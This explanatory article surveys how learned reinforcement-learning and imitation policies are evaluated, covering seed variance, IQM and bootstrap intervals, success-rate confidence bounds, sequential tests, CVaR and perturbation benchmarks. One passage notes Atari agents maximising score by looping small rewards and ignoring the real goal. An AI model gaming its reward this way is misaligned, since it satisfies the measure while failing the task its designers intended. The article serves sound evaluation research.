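# Evaluating Learned Reinforcement Learning Policies: Robustness, Transfer and Falsifiability

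## What is measured when a learned policy is evaluated

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a computer program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Training produces a policy, a rule that maps what the program observes to the action it takes. The policy is now usually a neural network with too many parameters for anyone to tell what it will do by reading them. Researchers have trained policies to play video games, race drones and time traffic lights.

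Evaluation measures how a policy behaves after training. The usual first measurement is its average score in the environment where it was trained. A high score there does not establish whether the policy withstands disturbances (robustness), whether it works in new environments (transfer), or whether any test could disprove claims about it (falsifiability).

### Agent, environment and return

Reinforcement learning is usually described in terms of an agent, which chooses actions, and an environment, which returns a new state and a number called the reward after each action. For example, when a simulated two-legged robot is learning to walk, the policy receives the joint angles and the tilt of the trunk many times a second and outputs a torque for each motor. The simulator computes how the body moves and returns a reward, which might be the forward speed minus a penalty for energy use. An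 episode starts with a reset and ends when the robot falls or time runs out.

The mathematical name for such an environment is a Markov decision process, or MDP. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, writes it as five items, here in slightly simplified notation:

M = (S, A, ρ, R, P)

S is the set of states and A the set of actions. ρ gives the probability of each starting state, R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ follows. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever path led there. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards in one episode, and the expected return is its average over everything random in the start, the environment and the policy:

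J(π, M) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away keeps about 37% of its value. Agents usually train with a discount, but researchers who use Atari games report undiscounted scores. Castro points out that this evaluates agents on a somewhat different objective from the one they optimised, and he asks authors to state the γ used for training and the γ used for evaluation. A high score also does not always mean that the agent has done the task. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, note that in some games an agent can maximise its score by collecting small rewards in a loop and ignoring what a human player would call the goal.

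A policy has an expected return only in a particular environment, so J takes both the policy and the environment as arguments. Much of what follows is about which environment to use.

To estimate J, an evaluator has to run the policy. A dataset of recorded situations, like those used to test image classifiers, does not work because each observation depends on the actions that came before it. As *A Study of Continual Learning Methods for Q-Learning* (2022) points out, a recording would force the policy through a predetermined sequence of actions, when the test is supposed to measure how the policy chooses them. The evaluator instead sets the learning rate to zero, switches off exploration, and lets the policy act, so that every episode tests the same policy. The average over a finite number of episodes is still an estimate and needs a confidence interval.

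### Claims about an algorithm and claims about a policy

A training algorithm takes an environment and produces a policy. A number called the training seed fixes the random choices the algorithm makes along the way, including the initial weights of the network. Different seeds give different policies. Saying that an algorithm learns to walk is therefore a claim about the whole population of policies it can produce, not only about the one that makes a particular robot walk.

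In *TOYBOX*, Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) give an example of how much one trained agent's performance can differ from what its algorithm usually achieves. They trained agents with three standard algorithms, using ten seeds each, on both the original Atari games and their own reimplementations, and ran each agent for thirty games. On Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, one seed of the ACKTR algorithm produced an agent whose average scores were all below 2. A single level of Breakout is worth 432 points. Someone who tested only that agent would have wrongly rejected a serviceable algorithm, and deploying the agent because of the algorithm's reputation would have meant using a player that was useless at the game.

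Small samples of seeds can easily miss such cases. In her MIT lecture *Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning*, Wu (2024) says that five or fewer training runs are typical and recommends roughly ten to twenty. She also cites a simple navigation task on which about 5% of one common algorithm's runs turn out badly. At that rate, five runs would include no bad ones about 77% of the time. More seeds help test a claim about the algorithm, but not a claim about a particular network, such as one about to be loaded onto a robot. That claim requires testing the network itself on more episodes and more kinds of episode.

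It is not always clear which kind of claim a published score supports. Machado and colleagues recommend reporting the average score over the last episodes of training, while the agent is still learning, because they want to reward algorithms that improve steadily. This is a sensible way to measure an algorithm, but the parameters keep changing during those episodes, so the average does not measure the performance of any single policy.

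### Testing in the training environment

Testing a model on its own training data is an elementary mistake in most of machine learning, but it became normal procedure in reinforcement learning. This is partly because the field states its problem as collecting as much reward as possible in a given MDP. As Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) observe in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, this formulation does not separate a training stage from a testing stage.

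The Arcade Learning Environment, released in 2013, then reinforced the habit of testing agents in the same environment where they trained. It gives programs access to dozens of Atari 2600 games, and it became the standard benchmark after 2015, when a system called DQN (Deep Q-Network) reached human-level scores on many of them. The benchmark's designers intended researchers to tune an algorithm on a few games and report results on the rest, but on each game the agent was still trained and tested in the same environment. Castro finds that even this split between games has become less common. Researchers also could not easily build a modified Breakout for testing, because the source code of the original games is not public.

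Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018) argue in *ToyBox* that fitting a policy closely to its training environment is perfectly reasonable if the agent will only ever operate there. They object when researchers also draw conclusions about reasoning or generalisation from the agent's score in that environment.

An agent can score well on Atari games by memorising a good sequence of joystick moves and replaying it without responding to the screen. This works because every game starts in the same state and the emulator is deterministic, so the same moves always lead to the same result. Some of the benchmark's creators built a program called the Brute to exploit this. It keeps a tree of every history it has tried, follows the best one found so far, and occasionally deviates at random to look for a better one. In a 2015 comparison, it outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

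The response of Machado and colleagues, which reached journal publication in 2018, was "sticky actions". At each step, with probability ς, the environment ignores the action the agent has just chosen and repeats the previous one. They set ς to 0.25. An agent that keeps asking for a new move then has a one-in-four chance of waiting at least one step for it, and a one-in-sixteen chance of waiting at least two. Alternatives such as starting each game after a random pause left everything after the start deterministic, and programs like the Brute still did well under them. With sticky actions the Brute collapsed:

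| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

These figures are averages over the last 100 episodes of training, and each program trained under the condition in its column. They show that DQN can learn in a sticky environment and the Brute cannot, but not how a DQN policy trained in the deterministic game would perform when tested with sticky actions. Later work still adopted the proposal. *Dopamine* (2018) presents a software framework for this kind of research that uses sticky actions by default. It reports that they usually lower scores, but that the improved algorithm Rainbow still outperforms DQN.

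Sticky actions catch a program that blindly replays moves, but neural networks can memorise in other ways, as Zhang and colleagues showed in the same year. They trained agents on randomly generated mazes, with a maximum reward of 2.1 per maze, and varied only the number of training mazes. On the simplest type of maze, the best agents with convolutional networks (the usual kind for images) scored 2.1 in training whether they had 10 mazes or 10,000. On unseen mazes, the agents trained on 10,000 still scored 2.1, but those trained on 10 scored −0.1. The researchers then took agents trained without sticky actions and tested them with sticky actions on the training mazes, which the Atari comparison had not done. The badly overfitted agents kept their high scores, because an occasional repeated step moves an agent only slightly off its path and the networks could handle that. The test therefore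 barely distinguished between agents that scored very differently on new mazes.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap on Atari itself. The agents had trained for 200 million frames with a sticky-action probability of 0.25. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so its height predicts the ball's height, and earlier work had found that agents relied on this shortcut. One new variation freezes the opponent while the ball travels towards the agent, which makes the game no harder for a person. The paper tested one variation in each of 15 games, nearly all chosen to be easier or at least no harder than the original. IMPALA, the most robust of the pixel-based algorithms, lost more than half its performance on 10 of them, though its average over a broader set of variations stayed above the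 expert-human level. About 130 people played the same games, and their scores rose on 13 of the 15 variations.

### Robustness, transfer and falsifiability

Suppose the walking robot has finished training on flat ground and engineers have frozen its policy. Its nominal performance is its expected return on flat ground, or the share of episodes it finishes there without falling.

Robustness is how well the policy keeps that performance on the same task under a stated set of disturbances. To measure it, an evaluator might shove the robot from the side or add noise to its tilt sensor, without training the policy on the disturbance, and compare J(π, M′) in the disturbed environment M′ with J(π, M) in the original.

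Transfer is performance in environments or tasks not used in training. For the robot, that might mean gravel, a staircase, or a physical machine in place of the simulated one. Some transfer tests allow further learning. Transfer without further learning is called zero-shot transfer. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the usual measure of it, which is the gap between performance on the training environments and on the test environments.

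Falsifiability is a property of claims about a policy, such as "the robot has learned to balance". Almost nothing could refute that claim, because if the robot falls after a push, a defender can reply that the push was unreasonable. A testable version might say that after a sideways push of ten newton-seconds, at a random moment in its stride, the robot stays upright for five seconds in at least 95% of trials. Thirty falls in a hundred trials would refute this version. Both claims describe the same policy, so it makes little sense to call the policy itself falsifiable or unfalsifiable.

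Whether a claim can be refuted also depends on the test environment. DQN's developers had speculated that a strong Breakout agent learns to dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball gets behind the bricks and clears them quickly. Checking this in the original emulator required laboriously working out which memory cells hold the bricks. Foley and colleagues rebuilt the game so that they could edit it at any moment, then set up boards with a tunnel finished except for one brick. An agent that seeks out tunnels should hit that brick quickly wherever it is. Their two agents sent the ball to habitual places whatever the board looked like. The one trained for 10 million steps favoured the right side, and the one trained for 50 million favoured the centre column. The tunnelling claim therefore failed for those two policies. Both were trained with a different algorithm, PPO, so the result is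 not direct evidence about the DQN agent that prompted the speculation.

### Which changes count as the same task

A push seems clearly to test robustness and a staircase to test transfer, but a slippery floor is harder to classify. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) treats physical properties such as gravity and friction as a "context" that changes the environment's dynamics but not the reward, so performance under unseen contexts counts as generalisation. An engineer who wets the laboratory floor and calls it a robustness test may be measuring the same quantity, J(π, M) at low friction.

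The mathematical definition of an MDP does not settle whether two tasks count as the same environment. In the maze experiments, Zhang and colleagues formally treat each new maze as a new starting state within one MDP, although most people would call it a new environment. Evaluations of the same Atari game can also differ in their settings. Castro notes that two popular libraries end an episode when the player loses a life and two others do not, and that this option alone can change reported scores considerably.

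Research traditions tend to summarise results differently. According to *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), robust reinforcement learning looks for the best policy in the worst-case environment, while generalisable reinforcement learning looks for one that does well in the average environment. This distinction is a useful guide to the literature, but it does not define the boundary between the two, since a study can also report the average result over pushes or the worst result over terrains.

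The evaluator has to choose which variations count as the same task, and this choice can change which method ranks first. In a comparison of traffic-light control methods that Wu describes, a fixed timetable with no learning ranked fifth of six on a standard benchmark. It ranked first when her group widened the task to intersections modelled on Salt Lake City, with 164 distinct configurations. For the walking robot, an honest evaluator would list the floors, loads and pushes that count as "walking", and say which of them occurred in training, before anyone sees the results.

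### Policies that learned by imitation

Many of the best-measured robot policies of 2025 and 2026 learned from demonstrations instead of reward. Their developers recorded the demonstrations, often with people operating the robot remotely, and trained a network to reproduce the recorded actions. The same tests apply to these policies because Foley and colleagues use "policy" to mean a function, possibly random, from states to actions. Computing J(π, M) requires only such a function and an environment to run it in, regardless of how the parameters were learned.

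A policy learned only from demonstrations has no training reward to reuse, so the evaluator has to supply a measure of success. If the measure is 1 when the robot puts the cup on the shelf and 0 when it does not, J becomes a success rate. The training environment becomes the rooms, objects and camera positions in the demonstrations. The kind of training also matters when an evaluator tries to explain a failure. A robot that learned from reward may have found an unintended way to collect it, an explanation that does not apply to a robot that learned only by copying.

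## Measuring task performance and its uncertainty

An engineer who trains a walking controller with five seeds and runs each policy for 100 episodes ends up with 500 scores, but only five policies. The scores vary for two reasons. Different seeds produce policies of different quality, and any one policy does better in some episodes than in others, because starting positions, sensor noise and its own random choices vary. Let σ_seed be the standard deviation of the policies' true average returns, and σ_ep the standard deviation of one policy's episode scores around its own average. With S seeds and E episodes per seed, the overall average has variance

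Var = σ_seed² / S + σ_ep² / (S × E)

Extra episodes shrink only the right-hand term. Suppose σ_seed is 10 points and σ_ep is 30. Five seeds with 100 episodes each give a standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and the truth) of 4.7 points. Running 10,000 episodes per seed lowers it only to 4.5, while spreading the original 500 episodes over twenty seeds, with 25 each, lowers it to 2.6. Extra episodes therefore cannot replace extra seeds when the claim is about the algorithm. For one frozen policy, the σ_seed term drops out.

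In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) measured variation between training seeds and between games played by the same policy on five Atari games. They trained ten policies with each of three algorithms and recorded 100 games per policy. In one case, all ten policies had a similar spread of scores, so someone who played only a few games with each could have mistaken chance variation between games for a difference between seeds. On Breakout, one algorithm averaged 209.3 with a standard error of 3.2, yet individual games covered nearly the whole range of scores possible on the first level. On Q*bert, another algorithm's scores fell into two clusters, and its average of about 2,425 was among the least common scores. Clary, Foley and colleagues recommend publishing the whole distribution, which requires playing more games but no more training.

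They also warn against selecting the best of several policies and publishing the score used to select it, because that score is partly due to luck. If ten policies are equally good and each score has a standard error of 3 points, the highest score will overstate that policy's performance by about 4.6 points on average. Running the chosen policy on fresh episodes and reporting only those results removes the bias.

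### Two averages of one algorithm

Much of the present concern with seeds goes back to Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*. They trained the TRPO algorithm ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, changing only the seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two learning curves looked like those of different algorithms, and a t-test averaged over the training period gave p = 0.0016. Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, and some of these splits are bound to look lopsided. But a researcher who has run only five seeds has just one such group and cannot tell whether it is typical. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) had reported the same effect slightly earlier, and noted that several public codebases included a search for the best seed.

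Henderson and colleagues asked for confidence intervals, significance tests and an estimate of how many runs a comparison needs. In one of their own comparisons, on a walking task, the algorithm ACKTR beat DDPG by 44% on average, but the 95% confidence interval for that difference ran from −81% to +112%, so the result did not establish which algorithm was better. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), all the deep reinforcement learning papers that Henderson and colleagues reviewed, including their own, used five seeds or fewer.

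### Summarising scores across many tasks

Benchmarks usually contain many tasks, so scores on different scales must be combined. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) studied this problem on Atari 100k, a set of 26 games on which an agent may practise for only two to three hours of play. They trained five published algorithms 100 times on every game, then drew small samples from those runs to see what a laboratory with three, five or ten runs would have reported. The median over games, which is the usual summary, needed 50 to 100 runs to stabilise. Some published medians were substantially wrong, and one pair of algorithms may have been ranked in the wrong order.

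Few laboratories can afford 100 runs, so Agarwal and colleagues proposed tools that work with about three to ten. They start by normalising each score between two reference players:

x = (score − random score) / (human score − random score)

A normalised score of 0 means the policy plays no better than random button presses, and 1 means it matches an average human. M games with N runs each give M × N normalised scores. For example, four games with two runs each might give the sorted scores 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2 and 12.5. Their mean is 2.0, or "twice human level", although only two of the eight runs reached human level. Real benchmarks also have such outliers. In one re-examination of algorithms, two had normalised scores above 50 on the game James Bond.

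The interquartile mean, or IQM, drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. Here that leaves 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, with an average of 0.55. The median also resists outliers, but it depends almost entirely on the middle of the ranking, so an agent could score zero on almost half the games without changing it. The IQM uses half the data, so it detects a given improvement with far fewer runs than the median.

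A performance profile keeps all the scores. For each threshold τ it plots the share of runs that scored above τ:

F(τ) = (number of the M × N scores above τ) / (M × N)

In the example, F(0.5) is 50%, F(1) is 25% and F(2) is 12.5%. When one algorithm's curve lies above another's everywhere, the choice between them is easy. More often the curves cross, and the ranking depends on which summary the evaluator picks.

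Each of these figures still needs an interval, which the stratified bootstrap supplies:

1. For each game separately, draw N runs at random from its N runs, with replacement, so that some runs appear twice and others not at all.
2. Compute the statistic, such as the IQM, from the resampled scores of all the games together.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Report the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the results as the 95% interval.

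"Stratified" means that each resample contains N runs of every game. With three runs of a single game there are only ten distinct resamples, too few for a useful interval, but across 26 games the combinations multiply. Even so, when Agarwal and colleagues checked the method against 200 runs of one algorithm, they found that the intervals were reliable from about ten runs but too narrow at three. The games stay fixed across resamples, so the interval does not cover uncertainty about how the algorithm would do on other games.

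They then applied these tools to published results. On Procgen, a benchmark of 16 procedurally generated games, they estimated the chance that a newer method beats an older one on a randomly chosen game. For one method that its developers had presented as an improvement, the chance was only 40–50%. They prefer intervals to the significance tests that Henderson's group recommended, because a non-significant result does not show that two algorithms are equal, and with enough data even a trivial difference becomes significant.

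The IQM excludes the worst quarter of the scores, so an algorithm that fails badly on 5% of its seeds, like the one in Wu's lecture, can have the same IQM as one that never fails.

### How far current work follows this advice

Reinforcement learning researchers have adopted the formulas more readily than the larger samples. *CIG* (2026), a paper on how agents explore, calls the IQM with stratified bootstrap intervals the "community accepted way" to report results, but uses only five seeds. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) also reports intervals over seeds, but computes them as the mean ± 1.96 standard errors, which suits large samples. For five seeds, Student's t-distribution gives a multiplier of 2.78, so using 1.96 would make the interval about 30% too narrow.

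Fast simulators make larger samples practical. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning under safety limits, trained every method with 20 seeds on eight environments. The half-width of the 95% interval fell from about 90% of the mean at two seeds to 40% at three and 22% at five, and improved little after that. On two environments, the interval was narrower at three seeds than at 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results. On the hardest environments, the half-width was still about 30% of the mean at 20 seeds because training occasionally failed altogether.

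The number of seeds a comparison needs depends on the size of the difference. To detect a true difference Δ between two algorithms whose results vary between seeds with standard deviation σ, each algorithm needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ²

seeds. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference, at 80%. *What Broke & Why* (2026) applies this to reinforcement learning of language models, where σ was about 5 percentage points. A gain of 5 points needs 16 seeds per method, a gain of 3 points needs 44, and a gain of 2 points needs about 99.

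Robotics is further behind in reporting uncertainty. *PhAIL* (2026) surveys 13 papers from 2023–2025 on vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements and mostly learn from demonstrations. The typical paper ran 10 to 20 trials per condition, and none of the 13 gave confidence intervals. The survey lists one exception, a study by the Toyota Research Institute with 50 physical and 200 simulated trials per condition. Some papers now acknowledge the gap. *NoTVLA* (2025) describes its success rates as estimates for a single trained network that don't account for variation between training runs. Such estimates can still support claims about that network.

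### What a success rate can establish

Suppose a robot succeeds in 18 of 20 trials. Its observed success rate is 90%, but the exact 95% interval, known as the Clopper–Pearson interval, runs from about 68% to 99%. The lower end is the true rate at which 18 or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which 18 or fewer would. The familiar "mean ± 1.96 standard errors" gives 77% to 103%, which is impossible. Wilson's formula, a common alternative that stays between 0 and 100%, gives 70% to 97%. For k successes in n trials, with p = k/n and z = 1.96, it is

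[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

*LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) tabulates the uncertainty in a measured success rate for experiments with ten trials. Eight successes are compatible with any true rate from 49% to 94%, and ten successes are compatible with a true rate as low as 72%.

Suppose a policy runs 300 episodes without a failure. If its true failure rate is f, the chance of that is (1 − f)³⁰⁰. This drops to 5% when f is about 1%, so the evaluator can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. The rule of three gives a quick estimate of this upper bound, which is roughly 3/n after n trials with no failures. By this rule, a policy would need about 30,000 episodes without a failure to support the claim that it "fails less than once in 10,000 episodes".

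Comparing two policies takes more trials than most people expect. To tell a success rate of 80% from one of 90%, with the same 5% false alarms and 80% power as before, each policy needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 200

trials. With 20 trials each, the experiment would detect the difference only about one time in seven. Rates near the middle are harder still, because outcomes vary most there: the survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives about 356 trials per policy to separate 60% from 70%. Even the 50 physical trials of the Toyota study can settle only much larger differences. In simulation the remedy is cheap. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, runs ten episodes per task, which leaves about ±30 points of uncertainty on a task with a 50% success rate, and advises at least 100 for anyone who wants to compare policies task by task.

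All these calculations assume independent trials. A robot in a simulated factory may start each job in the state the last job left, so *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) treats each whole run as one observation. Similarly, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) points out that the number of objects is the count that matters for claims about unfamiliar objects. If the claim is about new mugs in general, fifty trials with five new mugs are closer to five observations than to fifty.

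### Pairing the trials

An evaluator can get more from the same number of trials by giving both policies the same situations. In simulation this means common random numbers: the random draws that set the starting position, the obstacles and the wind are the same for policy A and policy B. If an episode is unusually hard, it is hard for both, and the difficulty cancels when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other:

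Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance is large when the same episodes tend to be hard for both policies. Suppose each policy runs once from the same 200 starting states. Both succeed in 155, only A succeeds in 5, only B succeeds in 25, and both fail in 15, so their success rates are 80% and 90%. Treating the results as separate samples gives the 10-point difference a standard error of 3.5 points. Pairing them by starting state reduces it to 2.6 points. Separate samples would need almost 80% more trials to reach the same standard error.

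Ibrahim, Ouerdane and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality*, build this pairing into a benchmark. Its problems also have known optimal solutions, so an evaluator can measure how far each policy falls short of the optimum as well as which policy performs better. Wu recommends pairing for comparisons between training algorithms too, and shows a case where pairing the runs made an unclear difference clear. The benefit depends on how much randomness the paired runs share. Two policies that act differently soon reach different states. If the simulator assigns random numbers in the order the program requests them, the policies may then face different winds, and the pairing is lost. It is safer to tie each random number to a particular event, such as the gust three seconds into the run.

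### Stopping early without fooling oneself

An ordinary significance test limits false alarms to 5% only if the evaluator fixes the number of trials in advance and tests once. Because robot trials produce results one at a time, an evaluator can instead test repeatedly and stop as soon as the new policy seems clearly ahead, but this raises the false alarm rate. If two policies are equally good and the evaluator tests after each of ten equal batches, the chance of finding a "significant" difference at some point is about 19%.

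*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces STEP, a test that compares two policies and can stop before all the planned trials are run. The evaluator chooses the largest number of trials per policy, say 500, and the acceptable risk of a false alarm, say 5%, where a false alarm means declaring a winner when the policies are equally good. STEP spreads this risk evenly over the 500 steps, so each step may add at most 0.01 percentage points. Before the trials begin, a program considers every possible pair of success counts at each step and computes how likely each pair would be if the two policies were equally good. It repeats this over a range of shared success rates, since the true one is unknown. It then marks the pairs at which the evaluator should stop and declare a winner, including as many as the limit on risk allows. During the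 experiment, the evaluator only has to look up the current counts. If they never reach a stopping point, the test ends without a verdict.

In one experiment, two versions of a towel-folding policy succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials. With STEP, 19 trials of each would have been enough to identify the better one if the limit had been set at 50 trials, and 23 if it had been set at 500. When two other policies scored 68% and 76% over 100 trials each, neither STEP nor the other sequential tests reached a decision, as the power calculation would suggest. STEP saved the most trials in a simulated block-stacking task with success rates of 0% and 3%, where it needed 225 trials per policy, 32% fewer than the 329 needed by the next best test. On a task with a wider gap between success rates, another test needed slightly fewer trials than STEP. All the tested policies had learned by imitation, but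 Snyder and colleagues note that the method also suits reinforcement learning policies with a reward of 0 or 1. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential comparison to graded scores.

The ordinary confidence interval also assumes a fixed number of trials, so an evaluator who stops early cannot use it. The evaluator can instead use a confidence sequence, a series of wider intervals that remain valid whenever the experiment stops.

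### Equal means and different tails

Even a precise mean can leave out what a user most needs to know. Consider two policies that each run for 100 episodes:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Episode scores | 50 at 90, 50 at 70 | 90 at 88, 10 at 8 |
| Mean | 80 | 80 |
| Interquartile mean | 80 | 88 |
| Mean of the worst 10% | 70 | 8 |

The mean does not distinguish A from B, and the IQM is higher for B because it excludes all of B's failures. Most buyers would still want A if a score of 8 meant that the robot fell down the stairs.

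The bottom row is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, a measure that came to reinforcement learning from finance. For a share α between 0 and 1, it is the mean return over the worst α of episodes. When returns vary continuously, the definition is

CVaR_α = E[ R | R ≤ q_α ]

where R is the return of an episode and q_α is the value that a share α of returns falls below. At α = 1 it equals the ordinary mean, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the worst case. To estimate it, an evaluator sorts the returns and averages the lowest αn of them. Finance texts usually define it for losses, where the worst values are the highest ones, and may write 95% for what is here 5%.

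In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models as agents that had to collect trade records from a faulty data service. GPT-4o ranked fifth by mean score, but its worst run scored 0, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 never scored below 0.787.

The evaluator also has to choose whether to measure the tail over one policy's episodes, which matters to someone about to deploy that policy, or over training seeds, which matters to someone about to train a new one. Either estimate needs a lot of data because it uses only a small part of the sample. At α = 5%, only the worst five of a hundred episodes are averaged, and a type of failure that occurs in 1% of episodes has a 37% chance of not appearing in any of the hundred.

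## Measuring robustness to perturbation

A robustness test changes the conditions under which a frozen policy runs and measures how much of its performance remains. The result depends on details that a phrase like "sensor noise" doesn't specify. Suppose the walking robot's tilt sensor is off by about two degrees. If the error takes a new random value at every step, much of it cancels out over a stride. If the sensor reads two degrees too high for the whole episode, the robot leans the same way at every step and may fall.

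### Specifying a perturbation

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is a software library and benchmark for robust reinforcement learning. It specifies each perturbation by its source (where it enters), factor (the quantity that changes), mode (how the program generates it), magnitude, and how often the program redraws it. A random seed makes the perturbation repeatable, and a schedule can vary it over time. Most of the examples below come from the paper's tests on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot.

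| Where the change enters | What it alters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | How the environment responds to an action | Motors at 80% of normal strength |
| Observation | What the policy receives | Random noise on every sensor reading |
| Action | The command that reaches the motors | A fixed offset on every motor |
| Reward | The feedback used for learning | Random noise added to the reward |
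| Latency | When readings or commands arrive | Commands 8 milliseconds late |
| Appearance and meaning | The camera image, or the objects and goals | A goal moved by 25 centimetres |

Unlike the other perturbations, a change in reward cannot affect a frozen policy's actions, because the policy no longer learns. Chen, Hu and colleagues therefore corrupt the reward during training and test the resulting policy in the normal environment. This tests the training algorithm.

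The same factor can be changed in several ways. One Hopper test holds motor strength at 80% of normal for the whole episode, another lowers it gradually from 100% to 80%, and a third cycles it between 80% and 120%. All three keep it within 20% of normal, but a policy that performs well with a constantly weak motor may not do so when the strength keeps changing. An adversarial perturbation depends on the policy under test. For observations, a program searches at every step for the change to the readings, within a fixed limit, that most alters the policy's output. Evaluators can also apply several perturbations at once.

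The effect of perturbing an action can change depending on whether the test applies the perturbation before or after the simulator clips the command to the permitted range. Suppose a motor accepts commands between −1 and 1, and the policy outputs 1.5. If the test subtracts 0.2 before clipping, the motor still receives 1 and the perturbation has no effect, whereas subtracting it after clipping reduces the command to 0.8.

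Perturbation magnitudes are hard to compare across factors and tasks. Noise of 0.1 may be trivial for a reading that varies by several units but severe for one that barely changes, so RobustRLlib can scale the noise to each reading's usual spread. It also groups magnitudes into four levels, but the same level can mean different amounts of change in different tasks. At the strongest level, motor strength is 60% or 140% of normal for the simulated runners and 5% of normal in one maze task.

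Robust-Gymnasium, a 2025 benchmark by Gu, Shi and colleagues, already covered most of this range, including combined changes. Chen, Hu and colleagues report that it evaluated four robust algorithms and did not test latency.

A policy's success can depend as much on when a change happens as on what changes. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) builds on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tabletop tasks in which a robot arm follows written instructions. It defines 22 changes made before an episode starts and 20 that begin while the robot is working. LingBot-VA, one of the 17 policies it tests, succeeded in 56.7% of episodes when the location where it had to place an object was moved beforehand, but in only 29.2% when the location moved during the task. For camera changes the pattern was reversed, with 6.3% success when the camera changed beforehand and 60.8% when it changed midway, possibly because a policy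 can complete part of the task before the camera changes.

### Averages and degradation curves

The simplest summary of such a test is the average over all K perturbed environments:

A(π) = [ J(π, M₁) + J(π, M₂) + … + J(π, M_K) ] / K

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares seven vision-language-action policies, which usually learn by imitation. It applies 22 perturbations at three severities to 40 LIBERO tasks, with five seeds per task. The seeds vary only the test episodes, because each policy is a single trained network. Each policy runs 13,200 perturbed episodes, plus 200 unperturbed ("clean") episodes for comparison.

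The average depends on how many perturbations of each kind the designers included. Ten of the 22 affect vision and two affect the physical scene. On average, the seven policies kept 57.8% of their clean success rate. Giving equal weight to the five groups (vision, language, the robot's sense of its own position, action, and scene) would raise this to 60.1%. Someone whose robot runs over a slow network would learn more from the 47.7% result for delayed actions alone.

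An average can also hide a complete failure under one perturbation. OpenVLA-OFT kept about 65% of its clean success rate under three of the four language perturbations, but only 0.4% when the instruction contained extra, irrelevant clauses. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, MolmoAct2 has the highest average success under changes made before the episode (71.2%), but it never succeeds under the one change in the "execution" category. LingBot-VA averages 68.7% and succeeds in 86.7% of episodes with the execution change. Which of these two policies is more robust depends on whether the buyer expects that change.

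A degradation curve shows performance at each perturbation magnitude. Under motion blur, OpenVLA-OFT kept 60.5% of its clean success rate at the mildest severity, 28.6% at the middle one and 2.2% at the strongest. TBD-VLA kept close to 68% at all three, so a plot that left out the clean score would make it look unaffected, even though the mildest blur had already lowered its success rate by nearly a third.

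A curve is easy to interpret only if its horizontal axis measures one thing. Chen, Li and colleagues also test what happens when a policy loses the readings of its own joints and gripper. The mildest severity replaces 10% of the readings with the previous reading, the middle one replaces half of them with zeros, and the strongest replaces all of them with zeros. The step from mild to middle therefore changes both how much information is missing and what replaces it, and readers cannot separate the two effects from the curve. Small bumps in these curves also mean little, since each point is based on 200 episodes.

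### The retention ratio and its denominator

The retention ratio is performance under perturbation divided by nominal performance:

Retention = J(π, M′) / J(π, M)

CogACT succeeded in 94.00% of clean episodes and 58.33% of perturbed ones, so its ratio of perturbed to clean success is 58.33 / 94.00 = 0.621. AVA-VLA succeeded in 95.00% of clean episodes and 49.67% of perturbed ones, for a ratio of 49.67 / 95.00 = 0.523. AVA-VLA ranks higher on clean success, but CogACT ranks higher on both measures of robustness, perturbed success and the ratio.

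| Policy | Clean success | Perturbed success | Drop in points | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogACT | 94.00% | 58.33% | 35.67 | 0.621 |
| AVA-VLA | 95.00% | 49.67% | 45.33 | 0.523 |
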